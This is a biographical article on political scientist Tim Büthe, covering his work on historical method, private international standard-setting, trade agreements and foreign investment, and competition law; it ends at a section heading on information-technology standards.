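# The career of Tim Büthe, political scientist at Duke University and the Technical University of Munich

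## Education and early work on historical method, 1990 to 2004

Tim Büthe is a political scientist who studies who writes the rules of global markets, especially the technical standards that private bodies set. He taught at Duke University from 2004 to 2016. Since July 2016 he has held the chair for international relations at the Hochschule für Politik, the school of politics and public policy attached to the Technical University of Munich (TUM). His work is relevant to the governance of artificial intelligence because lawmakers tend to leave the technical detail of AI rules to standards bodies. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and relies largely on European standards organisations to specify how developers can meet that requirement. Büthe had studied such bodies for more than fifteen years before he began working on AI around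 2020.

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, a process or a way of keeping accounts. For example, nearly all bank cards measure about 86 by 54 millimetres because banks follow a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. A card from a bank in Lisbon therefore fits a cash machine in Osaka. The standard is voluntary, but a bank that ignored it would issue cards that fit no machine. Other standards become binding when a legislature refers to them in a statute or a large buyer requires them in a contract.

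ISO and the IEC are non-governmental bodies. When such bodies, rather than states or treaty organisations, make the rules for a market, political scientists call it private regulation. They ask who sits on the committees and whose proposal wins, because the choice of standard can favour some firms over others. A manufacturer that already makes cards of the chosen size has nothing to change, while a competitor with a slightly different card has to retool. In Büthe's English profile at the Technical University of Munich, the word "technical" is in quotation marks in the description of his research on standards, presumably because setting them is not purely a matter of engineering.

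### From Frankfurt to Stanford

Büthe began his studies at the Goethe University in Frankfurt in 1990/91, according to his German-language profile at the Technical University of Munich, and then moved to the United States. He received a BA in government from Harvard in June 1995, with economics and history as related fields. The earliest publication on his curriculum vitae is a working paper from that year for Harvard's Center for European Studies, on the referendum in which Austrians voted to join the European Union. He then studied political science at Columbia University, where he received an MA in 1997, an MPhil in 1998 and a PhD in October 2002.

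Büthe returned to the Center for European Studies as a James B. Conant fellow in 2002/03. In the summer of 2003 he held a fellowship in transatlantic affairs at the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies in Washington. He spent 2003/04 as a fellow in Stanford's political science department, with the rank of visiting assistant professor.

Büthe had already begun two lines of research that would occupy him for decades, one on standards and the other on competition law, the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. He published an article on standards with Walter Mattli in October 2003 and a policy report on the subject with Jan Martin Witte in May 2004. In *The Politics of Antitrust and Merger Review in the European Union*, Büthe and Swank (2007) credited the Harvard and Stanford fellowships with making Büthe's share of the competition law research possible.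 Before either line of research had produced a major article, he had published a sole-authored one on method.

### How a narrative can test a model

*Taking Temporality Seriously* (2002) appeared as the lead article in an issue of the *American Political Science Review* in September 2002, a month before Büthe received his doctorate. People who study the past have long been divided between those who build models, simplified statements of which causes produce which effects, in the hope that they hold for many cases, and those who reconstruct particular histories in detail and distrust the simplification. Büthe argued that social scientists who want to explain historical processes should not choose between these approaches. Interest in the first approach has hardly weakened since. In *Just How Much of History Is Countable*, Carpenter (2023) remarked that not an hour now goes by without some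 scholar turning history into data for statistical analysis.

Büthe defined historical processes by their temporality, meaning that they unfold over time and that their timing and order are part of the explanation. Many ordinary models leave this out. For example, a researcher who compares the wealth of a hundred countries with their forms of government in a single year can list the countries in any order and get the same result. In a historical process, the result of one step can become a cause of the next, so the causes change as the process runs. This is a large part of why such processes are hard to model.

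In *The Evolution of Supranational Antitrust Enforcement and Control of Government Subsidies*, Büthe (2009) cited the 2002 article when he urged close attention to the sequence of events, especially where governments bargained over a change only after it had happened. As a hypothetical example, suppose six governments must decide unanimously whether to give the European Commission, the EU's executive, a new power. Five are against and one is in favour. If they negotiate first, the Commission does not get the power. But if companies have already brought complaints, the Commission has acted on them and the European court has backed it, the five need the sixth government's consent to take the power away, and they will not get it. The order of events changes the outcome even though the preferences and the voting rule are the same.

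This reasoning belongs to historical institutionalism, the study of how institutions change over time, in which the order of events and earlier choices limit later ones. Capoccia and Kelemen (2011), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, described a common form of the argument, in which choices at a turning point close off the alternatives and the resulting institutions then reinforce themselves. Büthe explicitly placed his explanation of European competition policy in this tradition.

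The model also needs evidence, but there is only one European Union, so researchers cannot compare a large number of cases in a table. Büthe proposed using narrative, which keeps the information about sequence that a table tends to lose. An ordinary narrative tests nothing, however, because its writer is free to include whatever makes a good story. Büthe therefore wanted the model to structure the narrative. The researcher works out from the model which actors matter, what they want, where they face a choice and what should happen first, and then writes the history at those points. The narrative can then serve as data that may contradict the model. If the model predicts that companies will press for a change before governments take it up, but the archives show governments moving first, that is evidence against the model.

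A researcher may choose the story to fit the theory. Letting the model structure the narrative arguably makes this worse, because the researcher then also uses the model to decide what to leave out, and readers cannot easily notice omissions. Scholars also usually know a good deal of the history before they build the model, so it is not very surprising when the two agree. Büthe acknowledged that using narratives as data raises methodological problems, including some that the debates of the time had not identified. He offered ways of "solving or minimizing" them, which suggests that some may remain.

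Büthe's later studies use two safeguards. The first is to tell the same history twice, under rival theories, as Büthe and Swank did for the Commission's power to approve or forbid mergers. One narrative followed the theory that bargains between governments drive European integration. It seemed to account for most of the major events, but Büthe and Swank concluded that it was wrong about some of them and about the causes, because nearly all the significant changes had taken place outside the big bargains. The other narrative followed a theory in which companies and other groups inside the member states push for change together with the Commission and the court. Büthe and Swank judged that this one explained the history better.

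They wrote both narratives and favoured one. A failed prediction that they cite seems more telling, because it was made before the outcome was known, while both narratives were written afterwards. In 1993 the political scientist Ethan Schwartz reasoned from the first theory that European merger review would be weak and inconsistent through the 1990s. The Commission instead became one of the most important merger regulators in the world.

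The second safeguard is to test a model on histories it was not built to explain. Büthe called such "out-of-sample performance" the gold standard for assessing a model, but granted that research on whole political histories will seldom yield enough cases for statistics. In the 2009 article he applied the model from the merger study to two neighbouring fields: the policing of cartels and monopolies, where the Commission gained authority much earlier, and the control of government subsidies, where it gained authority later and less completely. He found that the model helped explain why and when power had moved to the European level in both fields.

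This is a real but modest test, because both new cases come from the same institution under the same treaty, and Büthe and Swank had already noted two years earlier that the argument worked well in these two fields. The finding about timing also fits poorly with a caveat in their paper. They wrote that the theory at best predicts the direction of change and needs help from outside factors or other theories to explain when it comes, which is a significant gap in a method based on taking time seriously.

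### The dispute over transparency and the Collier Award

Cambridge University Press, which published the 2002 article, lists 184 later works that cite it. From January 2015 to January 2018, Büthe and Alan Jacobs of the University of British Columbia edited *Qualitative and Multi-Method Research*. It is the newsletter of the American Political Science Association (APSA) section for scholars who work with interviews, documents and fieldwork, or who combine these with statistics.

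Büthe and Jacobs took over during a dispute about research transparency. Since 2010, a group of political scientists under Arthur Lupia and Colin Elman had campaigned for "data access and research transparency" (DA-RT), the principle that authors should show readers their evidence and how they drew their conclusions from it. The campaign led to a change in the association's ethics guide in 2012. The Society for Political Methodology's *One Norm, Two Standards* describes a workshop at which thirteen editors of leading journals pledged to put new transparency standards into effect by January 2016. By the time Büthe and Jacobs published their first issue, the editors of 26 journals had signed up.

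Researchers who do statistical work can meet the demand fairly easily by posting their dataset and computer code, but publishing transcripts of interviews with dissidents under a dictatorship could put the dissidents in danger. Yanow (2018), a critic of the campaign, recalled that it became a major concern across American political science in the summer and autumn of 2015, largely because of the appeal to journal editors. The Comparative Politics Newsletter (2016) noted that some scholars had called for a delay when it ran its own symposium.

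Büthe and Jacobs gave most of their first issue as editors to a symposium on the subject, *Transparency in Qualitative and Multi-Method Research* (Büthe, Jacobs and colleagues, 2015). Their introduction, to which they contributed equally, sorts the demands for transparency into three questions: how the researcher gathered the evidence, how the conclusions follow from it, and how the published evidence relates to everything the researcher saw. The third question generalizes the earlier worry about narratives. A historian may quote every document correctly and still mislead by leaving out documents that point the other way. Büthe and Jacobs pointed out that a reader could fully check for this only with access to all the sources the researcher had consulted, a higher standard than journals usually set and very hard to enforce.

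The section had many sceptics, but the editors of its newsletter were fairly sympathetic to the reformers. They agreed that transparency was important for all empirical work, and they saw no reason to think that selective reporting was rarer in political science than elsewhere. However, they doubted that transparency could mean the same thing for every kind of research. Their contributors' essays supported this doubt. Katherine Cramer, who studies public opinion by listening to people's conversations, favoured transparent explanations but opposed making transcripts and fieldnotes public, while Timothy Pachirat called his essay "The Tyranny of Light". In the concluding essay, Büthe and Jacobs (2015) described where the contributors agreed and disagreed, and added that the issues were just as important for quantitative researchers who use ready-made datasets.

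Later in 2015, members of the section called for a wider consultation, which became known as the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations. Büthe and Jacobs led it, and its thirteen working groups each wrote a final report on what openness should mean for some part of qualitative research. Hundreds of political scientists took part.

In 2017 the section gave its David Collier Mid-Career Achievement Award jointly to Büthe and Jacobs. The award honours work on methods, their use in substantive research and service to the field. Mattli, Büthe's co-author, was among the nominators, and the selection committee included a former editor of the newsletter and a contributor to the 2015 symposium. In the citation, which the Technical University of Munich's *Tim Büthe wins the APSA QMMR David Collier Mid-Career Achievement Award* reproduces in part, the committee praised the two men's editing and called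 the deliberations "a mammoth enterprise". Among Büthe's publications, it singled out the 2002 article and *The New Global Rulers*, his 2011 book with Mattli on private standard-setting.

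## Duke University from 2004 and The New Global Rulers

Büthe joined Duke University in 2004 as an assistant professor of political science. From 2007 to 2009 he held a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health policy fellowship at the University of California, in Berkeley and San Francisco. Duke promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2012, the year after *The New Global Rulers* came out, and extended his post to public policy in 2013. From 2012 he was also a senior fellow of Duke's Kenan Institute for Ethics, where Duke lists him under the Rethinking Regulation project. He also published on foreign investment, aid and competition law in these years. *The New Global Rulers* grew out of research on standards that he had begun with Walter Mattli, then at Columbia and later at Oxford.

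### Technical merit or power

Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, asked whether technical merit or power determines international standards. Electrical plugs show why the answer is not obvious. Even countries with the same voltage use different plugs, which hampers trade, and some designs are less safe than they could be. Engineers can compare the designs for safety, but their expertise cannot settle which countries should pay to replace every socket.

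In one existing theory, the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli described standard-setting as a scientific search for the best solution. They argued that shared training and status insulate the experts on the committees from commercial interests and rivalry between states. The other theory came from realism, the school of international relations that explains outcomes by the power of states. The realist Stephen Krasner had argued that cooperation can benefit every country while the most powerful ones take the larger share of the gains.

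Mattli and Büthe started from a coordination game that economists call the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose the United States and Europe each have a plug design and rank the possible outcomes from 4 (best) down to 1. A common American plug is worth 4 to the Americans and 3 to the Europeans, and a common European plug is worth the reverse. If each side keeps its own design, both get 2. Both sides want a common plug, but they disagree about which one. The side that moves first has the advantage. If the European design is already the working draft, for example, the Americans do better by accepting it (3) than by holding out (2).

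Mattli and Büthe's main claim is that domestic institutions largely determine who moves first. Firms from countries whose standards systems fit the international bodies better hear about new projects sooner and argue for their preferences more effectively. Mattli and Büthe called this fit institutional complementarity. The advantage it gives is a form of power, though not the kind realists had in mind, and it is "largely accidental" because the national systems took shape long before international standards mattered much. This is a historical institutionalist argument about the order of events, and the article cites Büthe's 2002 work on the subject.

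### Why governments leave the rules to private bodies

As late as the mid-1980s, most new product standards were national. Successive trade agreements then lowered tariffs, and differences between standards became more noticeable as obstacles to trade. Some of these differences were deliberate. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a 1986 Japanese safety standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met. Japan officially justified it by saying that Japanese snow was different. It withdrew the standard after the United States and European governments complained, but by then the season's skis had been sold.

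Abolishing standards would have removed the obstacle, but also the safety and compatibility that many of them provide. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a summary of their book in The Regulatory Review, Büthe and Mattli wrote that governments had handed so much rule-making to private international organisations mainly because they wanted common standards but often lacked the expertise and staff to write them.

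The book focuses on three of these organisations. ISO and the IEC together produce about 85 percent of international product standards. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), based in London, writes rules for how companies report their finances. These affect, for instance, how much profit a company shows and therefore how cheaply it can raise money.

Product standards get much of their force from the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which obliges member states to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, explained in a 2025 report that the agreement does not make the standards themselves binding. However, a member can bring a case against another member whose regulations it considers an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that uses the ISO standard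 is less vulnerable to such a case than one that writes its own. Accounting standards gain force more directly, because governments require listed companies to use them. More than 85 countries had done so by late 2008, including every member of the European Union.

Private bodies do not always have this kind of authority. Büthe and Mattli distinguished four ways in which standards come about, depending on whether the rule-makers are public or private and whether they compete:

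| | Rule-makers compete | One body is the accepted forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Several agencies write rival specifications, and producers settle on one, often because it opens the most attractive market | A single agency writes the specification and imposes it |
| **Private** | Companies promote rival designs until one dominates, as Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc did | A non-governmental body develops one standard with interested parties, as ISO, the IEC and the IASB do |

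The book is about the bottom right-hand case. A company that dislikes a rival's disc format can try to sell a better one, but it has no comparable alternative if it dislikes an ISO standard. Companies therefore contest the standard within ISO, which makes ISO's procedures very important.

### Early information and a single voice

After an informal preliminary stage, ISO and the IEC develop a standard in five stages: proposal, preparation, committee work, enquiry and approval. The early stages settle the scope and basic principles, and the later ones fill in the details. To save time, the rules do not allow a return to an earlier stage unless the members reject the draft outright.

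An American manufacturer of infusion pumps might first hear of a new standard during the final vote and find that the draft assumes a connector it does not use. Its engineers may have an excellent argument for a different connector, but the working group settled the question a year earlier, when a European competitor who was present only had to persuade a few colleagues.

The second requirement is that a country's delegates present a single position. Both organisations work through national members, which each have one vote in the final stages, and aim for consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition. Objections need a technical justification. Committees generally try to accommodate every country that provides one, but this is difficult if the country's delegates contradict each other. The committee can then satisfy one of them and reasonably say that it has listened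 to the country.

European countries are well equipped for both tasks. Each usually has one main standards organisation, with a hierarchy much like ISO's. It has good reason to pass information down to firms and is used to combining their views into one national position. Two regional bodies also help the Europeans agree among themselves. The United States has several hundred organisations that write product standards, including some 300 trade associations and about 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with one another and earn part of their income from selling standards, so they tend to share what they know about international projects only with their own members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country in ISO but has no comparable authority over these organisations.

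Mattli and Büthe found few systematic differences in how firms rated the technical quality of American and European standards. The fragmented American system may therefore work well within the United States even if it is a poor fit for ISO.

### Product standards: a European advantage

Mattli and Büthe tested the argument with an online survey of firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between September 2001 and May 2002. The firms made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. The survey had 1,385 usable responses, a response rate of 32 percent, about twice what business surveys usually get.

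Eighty-seven percent of the American firms and 95 percent of the European firms expected more standards to become international. But while 93 percent of the European firms agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, only 52 percent of the American firms did. This gap would be hard to explain if standard-setting were a neutral search for the best design. Realism does not easily explain it either, since the United States and Europe were about equally powerful.

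The other results mostly fit the theory. About a fifth of American firms, but fewer than a tenth of European firms, said that initial proposals for international standards differed from their current practice often or very often. By the enquiry stage, the last at which a firm can influence the content, 83 percent of European firms usually knew about a relevant standard, compared with just under 70 percent of American firms. Firms overwhelmingly agreed that getting involved early mattered.

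Büthe and Mattli then compared firms that were alike in other respects, such as exports, size, switching costs and previous committee work. A European firm was still about 7 percentage points more likely than an American one to be involved often, and 11.5 points less likely to be involved rarely or never. These differences are moderate, but the advantages could add up over thousands of standards.

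The survey also found that hardly any firms often turned to their governments for help, though one would expect them to if state power decided the outcome. Sixteen percent of European firms often went to their national standards organisation, while only 3 percent of American firms often went to ANSI.

A simpler explanation for the European advantage is that Europe has more votes in ISO. Germany, Spain and Sweden each have one vote, the same as the United States. Under a 1991 agreement, the European standards body also sometimes leads joint projects, and its text can then become an ISO standard without further technical discussion in ISO. The survey is stronger evidence that European firms get information earlier than that this is the main reason they win. Early information and votes probably both matter, and the votes would help explain why a single European position is so valuable.

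A second objection is that large companies write the standards, whatever country they come from. Mattli and Büthe answered that company size made no significant difference once they took other factors into account. This seems to me their weakest finding, or at least the easiest to misread.

Firm size on its own strongly predicted involvement, but the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for factors such as exports and earlier committee work. Large firms tend to have more of both, which may explain why they take part more.

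### Accounting standards: an American advantage

The book's most interesting test is accounting, where the theory implies that the advantage should be reversed. Büthe and Mattli noted in *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the book's chapter on ISO and the IEC, that the IASB's procedures reward early involvement in a similar way. But in accounting, the United States has the unified system. The Financial Accounting Standards Board has written the country's accounting standards since 1973, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom each had their own board. Europe had an advisory group on financial reporting, but only 19 percent of the European executives who gave an opinion on its future expected it to become a regional standard-setter.

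Büthe and Mattli concluded that American interests tend to prevail in private financial rules and European interests in product rules. This is a strong argument against explaining both outcomes by the overall power of states, because neither side tends to prevail in both fields.

The evidence comes partly from a second survey, which closed in February 2008. In *Assessing the IASB*, Büthe and Mattli (2008) reported answers from senior finance executives at 749 listed companies: 208 in the United States, 194 in Germany, 135 in France and 212 in the United Kingdom. The average response rate was just over 20 percent. They had already sent early results from the American companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in a November 2007 letter.

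Americans who had tried to influence the IASB were much more confident than Europeans that their efforts had worked. Among those who had written comment letters, 93 percent of Americans considered them effective, compared with 51 percent of Europeans. For oral testimony at hearings, the figures were 89 and 40 percent. Americans also rated the IASB's accountability more highly, with 75 percent calling it good or very good, about twice the European share.

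The raw figures on information, however, go against the theory. Among European firms, 67 percent usually knew about a draft by the time it was open for comment, compared with 56 percent of American firms. Europeans were also more satisfied with how promptly they heard. There was almost no difference on the single voice. As a reason for not getting involved, 49 percent of Americans and 47 percent of Europeans agreed that their national accounting board represented them adequately.

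This may be because the two groups had different stakes. Nearly all the German and French companies and 84 percent of the British ones already used the IASB's standards, but only 18 percent of the American ones did. A finance director who has to apply a rule next year has more reason to follow its progress. The 2008 report did not adjust for this difference, so its figures on information are not a fair test of the theory.

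There is also a realist explanation for the American confidence. The IASB wanted the United States, the world's largest capital market, to adopt its standards, and in November 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a timetable for doing so. The IASB therefore had good reason to read American comment letters carefully, regardless of how well American firms were organised at home.

### Who can afford to take part

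Early involvement is expensive because firms generally pay for their own experts' time and travel, and a single standard can require many meetings. For this reason, Büthe and Mattli expected industry to vastly outnumber consumer groups and other participants, and rich countries to outnumber poor ones.

Public funding for groups that cannot afford to take part would address the most obvious barrier. A consumer organisation with a travel budget would still need engineers, because a committee can overrule an objection that has no technical justification. It would also need to know early which of several thousand working groups was about to decide something important. Steady funding for permanent technical staff would therefore probably achieve more than one-off travel grants.

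According to a later article, *Industry Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, industry's participation in international standard-setting increased over two decades. The article warns of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and notes that the laws that restrain capture within countries mostly don't apply to international bodies. Its examples come from health policy, which Büthe also covered in a later co-edited book on participation reforms.

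### Reception and the rise of China

The International Studies Association gave *The New Global Rulers* its 2013 award for the best book in the field. A Japanese translation appeared the same year, and Büthe lists reviews in nine journals, including *The Accounting Review* and *Perspectives on Politics*. *Domestic Institutions beyond the Nation-State* (2014), a review article in *World Politics*, placed the book in a "new interdependence approach", research on how domestic and international politics affect each other when economies are closely connected.

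The biggest change since the book has been the rise of China, which neither survey covered. Büthe and Mattli had found that states play little role in private standard-setting. Clingendael described China as the first country with a comprehensive national strategy for shaping international standards, in which companies and industry groups pursue the state's objectives. It contrasted this with the market-driven American model and the European Union's mix of private work and public oversight. It added that the Europeans had struggled to get their companies to engage strategically.

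Institutional complementarity may partly explain China's growing influence. A country whose government coordinates its companies should find it easy to present a single position in ISO. But China has also become a technological leader with a huge market, and Clingendael argued that technological leadership strongly affects a country's influence. The original comparison could largely set aside differences in power because the United States and Europe were so evenly matched. In China, coordination and economic power increased together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

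The theory also explains less where companies can bypass national delegations. Clingendael found that industry often prefers organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, because they work faster than ISO. Task Force participants attend as individuals and decide by "rough consensus" instead of a formal vote, so an American engineer does not need several hundred domestic organisations to agree on a position first.

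## Investment, competition policy and the move to Munich, 2004 to 2021

At Duke, Büthe also studied rules that mainly restrict governments. With Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, he asked whether developing countries attract more foreign investment when they sign trade agreements.

### Trade agreements and foreign investment

In a foreign direct investment, a company acquires lasting control of a business in another country, for instance by building a factory there. The company cannot easily move the factory once it is built, and the government can then raise its taxes or force it to buy parts from local suppliers. A government that wants the factory will promise not to do this, but the company has good reason to doubt the promise, because the government will have less need to keep it once the money is spent.

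In *The Politics of Foreign Direct Investment into Developing Countries* (2008), Büthe and Milner argued that trade agreements make such promises more believable, or what political scientists call credible commitments. Most of the agreements they studied had no specific provisions on foreign investors but committed governments to open markets. The other members watch whether a government complies, and many agreements let them bring a formal dispute if it doesn't. Breaking the promise therefore has worse consequences for a government than changing a domestic law.

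They tested this on 122 developing countries between 1970 and 2000, measuring each year's incoming investment as a share of GDP. They compared each country with itself over time, so that permanent features such as its location could not distort the result, and controlled for economic growth, political instability and other factors. Each additional preferential trade agreement (one between a limited group of countries) was associated with extra investment of about 0.2 percent of GDP a year. Membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor was associated with about 1.1 percent of GDP. These are large effects, since the average developing country received investment of barely 1 percent of GDP in the 1970s and about 2.5 percent by 2000.

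The causation could also run the other way, because multinationals that already own factories in a country may press its government to sign trade agreements. Büthe and Milner therefore predicted each country's agreements partly from those its neighbours had signed, which the country's own investors probably did not cause. The predicted agreements were still associated with more investment. In the 100 countries with enough data, the estimate rose from 0.28 to 0.73 percent of GDP, but its margin of error was wide, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

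Governments may also sign trade agreements as part of a general turn towards free markets, and investors may be responding to that turn rather than to the agreements. The effect of preferential agreements persisted when Büthe and Milner controlled for openness to trade and, in 82 countries, for an index of economic policy. However, the index mainly covers trade policy, budgets and inflation, and a reforming government usually changes many other policies too.

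Büthe and Milner also found fairly good evidence that access to a larger market is not the main reason trade agreements attract investors. If it were, an agreement with a large economy should bring in more investment than one with a small economy. The number of agreements predicted investment, but they found no significant effect when they weighted agreements by the size of the partners' economies.

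One of Büthe and Milner's examples is more ambiguous. Under an agreement that took effect in late 2001, the United States cut its average tariff on Vietnamese goods from 40 to 4 percent, and Vietnam promised to liberalise many of its laws over ten years. In a later survey, 43 percent of multinationals from outside the United States cited the agreement as a reason for investing in Vietnam. Büthe and Milner took this as a sign that Vietnam's promises had reassured investors in general. But the lower tariff could also explain it, since a Korean company that makes shoes in Vietnam for American customers benefits from that too.

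### Which agreements attract investors

If credibility matters, agreements that bind governments more tightly should attract more investment. In *Foreign Direct Investment and Institutional Diversity in Trade Agreements* (2014), Büthe and Milner tested this with data on 385 agreements and on investment in 122 countries from 1971 to 2007. They first separated agreements in force from those only signed. The average delay between signing and entry into force was 325 days, and for thirteen agreements it was more than 1,000 days. Only agreements in force had a detectable effect on investment. Each one raised it by 0.274 percent of GDP over about five years, or about an eighth of the average inflow.

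Büthe and Milner then looked at what the agreements contained. Some require governments to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones, and some let a third party, such as a WTO panel, settle disputes. They gave each agreement one point for no investment clause, two for a general clause and three for a strict one. By this measure, an agreement with a strict clause brought in more foreign investment than one without any clause, by 0.316 percent of GDP. For third-party dispute settlement, the equivalent figure was 0.252 percent.

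These figures depend on the scoring, which assumes that a strict clause makes an agreement three times as effective. Büthe and Milner also counted agreements with and without investment clauses separately. The short-run estimates were 0.24 percent of GDP for agreements with the clauses and 0.13 percent for those without, and only the first was statistically significant. But each had a standard error of about 0.10, so the data do not clearly show that the two differ. The evidence that trade agreements attract investment is stronger than the evidence about particular clauses.

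Comparisons between similar countries provide some further evidence that the clauses increase investment. In 27 matched pairs, investment was about the same before the agreements took effect, and afterwards grew more in the countries whose agreements had investment clauses. One pair was Romania and Russia in 1993, but their agreements differed in more than the clause, since Romania's was with the European Community and Russia's was with Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova. However, the overall effect of trade agreements largely persisted when Büthe and Milner left out all agreements with the United States, the European Union and Japan.

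A government that attracts investment in this way gives up some freedom to change its policies. In 2009, a Canadian mining company used a Central American trade agreement to bring a case against El Salvador, which had not issued permits for a gold mine. The company said this had made its $77 million investment worthless. El Salvador won the case in 2016, but Büthe and Milner had already reported that foreign investment fell after the company filed it.

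Büthe also studied the money that private donors send to poorer countries. Büthe, Major and de Mello e Souza (2012) used the financial records of most of the large American aid organisations to map, for the first time, where their money went. They found no support for the common claim that these organisations systematically put their own interests first when choosing which countries to help.

### The spread of competition law

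Büthe and Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School wrote about the competition law clauses in some trade agreements. They also led a project on antitrust law in open economies, for which the US National Science Foundation provided about $216,000 between 2012 and 2015.

Competition law was once largely confined to the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Büthe and Cheng (2019), in *When Is IO Membership Just Cheap Talk*, described its spread to nearly the whole world within thirty years, including many countries with weak and corrupt administrations. Many economists expect competition to lower prices and increase growth, but governments had this motive for adopting competition laws long before most of them did so, and it therefore does not explain the timing.

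Links between countries probably help explain the spread of competition law. These links include trade agreements and the International Competition Network, which the United States and Europe founded in 2000/2001 so that officials from competition agencies could exchange experience and develop common practices. Büthe and Shahryar Minhas worked on a spatial analysis of the law's spread, which tests whether a country's decisions depend on those of the countries it is connected to. He and Moohyung Cho studied South Korea, which went from adopting other countries' competition rules to promoting rules itself.

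The European Union already had competition law, and the question was how the Commission gained authority over it. Merger control is a good example. The 1957 treaty had rules on cartels and monopolies but none on mergers. In 1973, the European court accepted that the Commission could use the monopoly rules against some mergers. The Commission proposed a merger law the same year, but the governments could not agree on one. In 1987, the court held that the cartel rules could also apply when one company bought shares in another. The governments adopted a merger law in 1989, when the Commission already had some power over mergers and companies wanted clearer rules.

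As Büthe and Swank had argued, the governments largely confirmed a change that had already begun. The Commission's resulting power extends well beyond Europe. In 2001, it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US authorities had approved the deal. Büthe and Swank also worked on a paper comparing this decision with the Commission's approval of Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas four years earlier.

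### Competition law and innovation

In theory, competition law could either encourage or discourage innovation. A company that divides the market with its rivals has little need to improve its products, so a ban on cartels should give it a reason to. But if competition drives profits close to zero, the company may have no money for research. Historians had found that antitrust enforcement prompted individual firms or their competitors to innovate, while the few statistical studies, most of them on a single country, had produced conflicting results.

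Büthe and Cindy Cheng, whose doctoral work he had supervised at Duke, published a much larger study as a chapter of the World Bank's *A Step Ahead* (2017). The study covered more than a hundred countries over half a century. They found that patenting increased significantly after countries introduced a competition law, even when they controlled for other political and economic causes. They were surprised to find the same effect in developing countries.

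In their 2019 paper, Büthe and Cheng counted a law as a competition law only if it aimed to protect competition in the national economy and at least banned cartels. Austria passed a "cartel law" in 1951, but it only required companies to register their cartel agreements if they wanted the courts to enforce them. Austria did not clearly ban cartels until 2005, so going by the 1951 law's name would date the country's first competition law more than fifty years too early.

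Innovation is harder to measure. Büthe and Cheng counted the patent applications that each country's inventors filed in the United States, where every application faces the same standard, and separately counted those they filed at home. Home applications better capture inventions that solve local problems, but patent offices differ in strictness. Both measures miss unpatented improvements, which may matter more in poorer countries.

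A more serious difficulty is that companies also use patents to keep competitors out. Büthe and Cheng themselves suggested that a dominant firm expecting legal restrictions might turn to patents and licensing as another way to profit from its market power. Some of the additional patents could then reflect a change in how firms protect their profits rather than more useful invention.

In the 2019 paper, Büthe and Cheng asked why the law should work in countries that often fail to enforce their laws. They found that its effect on patenting depended on whether a country belonged to the International Competition Network and took part in it. Joining requires only a declaration to the network's secretary, so they expected little from membership alone. They expected more from the meetings, where officials learn from each other and have to justify unusual practices to their peers. But an agency that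 regularly sends people to international meetings probably also has more staff and stronger political support at home, so attendance may reflect an agency's capability more than it improves it.

This work brought technology into Büthe's research on competition. He now examined how law affects the development of new products, using historical cases that included General Electric's light bulbs, Kodak's film and IBM's computers. In his research on standards, he had mostly asked who gains when several technical solutions already exist.

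### The chair in Munich

Büthe took up the HfP's newly created chair for international relations on 1 July 2016. The Bavarian parliament had reformed the school in 2014 and attached it to TUM, which specialises in engineering and the natural sciences. He also joined the university's School of Governance and School of Management. He remained an associate research professor at Duke until 2018, and in September 2019 he was still a senior fellow of its Kenan Institute for Ethics.

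Büthe was associate dean of the School of Governance from October 2017 to October 2020, then associate dean for research until October 2021, when TUM merged the school into its new School of Social Sciences and Technology. He kept his chair at the HfP and now belongs to both the new school and the School of Management. He became chair of the TUM Senate in November 2022, according to *Wissenschaftliche Veröffentlichungen*, the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities' list of his publications and offices. The academy elected him a full member in April 2024.

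The chair's research covers more than trade and competition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Büthe and several co-authors studied vaccine hesitancy in eight European countries. The Technical University of Munich's *Research* page also lists the governance of new technologies, including digital platforms and artificial intelligence, and ways to strengthen democratic participation in that governance.

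### Voice and influence

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli had pointed out that some groups often cannot afford to take part in the work of international bodies. Many such bodies have changed their procedures to involve these groups. *Rethinking Participation in Global Governance* (2022), which Büthe edited with Joost Pauwelyn, Martino Maggetti and Ayelet Berman, examines whether such reforms in finance and health gave the groups voice and influence. The project began with a Swiss grant of about $310,000 for 2015 and 2016.

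Büthe and Mercy DeMenno wrote the chapter that sets out the book's framework for analysing voice and influence. Voice does not guarantee influence. A health body might invite comments on a draft guideline, receive fifty from patients' groups and change nothing. Influence is also hard to prove, because even if the final guideline matches what a group asked for, the committee might have written the same text anyway.

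Büthe and Cheng contributed a chapter on comparing similar countries. They use coarsened exact matching, which sorts countries into broad bands, for instance by income and population, and compares those in the same bands. This makes researchers less likely to credit a reform with a difference due to wealth or size, though it cannot remove every difference between the countries. Büthe also co-wrote a chapter on India and the Philippines in global health governance. India has a far larger pharmaceutical industry, which could give it influence under almost any procedure.

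In a 2024 interview for *Kurz vorgestellt*, Akademie Aktuell's series on new members of the Bavarian Academy, Büthe said he was particularly interested in how participation, efficiency and legitimacy affect each other in the governance of markets and technology. These aims can conflict, since a committee that waits for every affected group to comment may finish its standard after companies have settled on a design.

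### Standards for information technology

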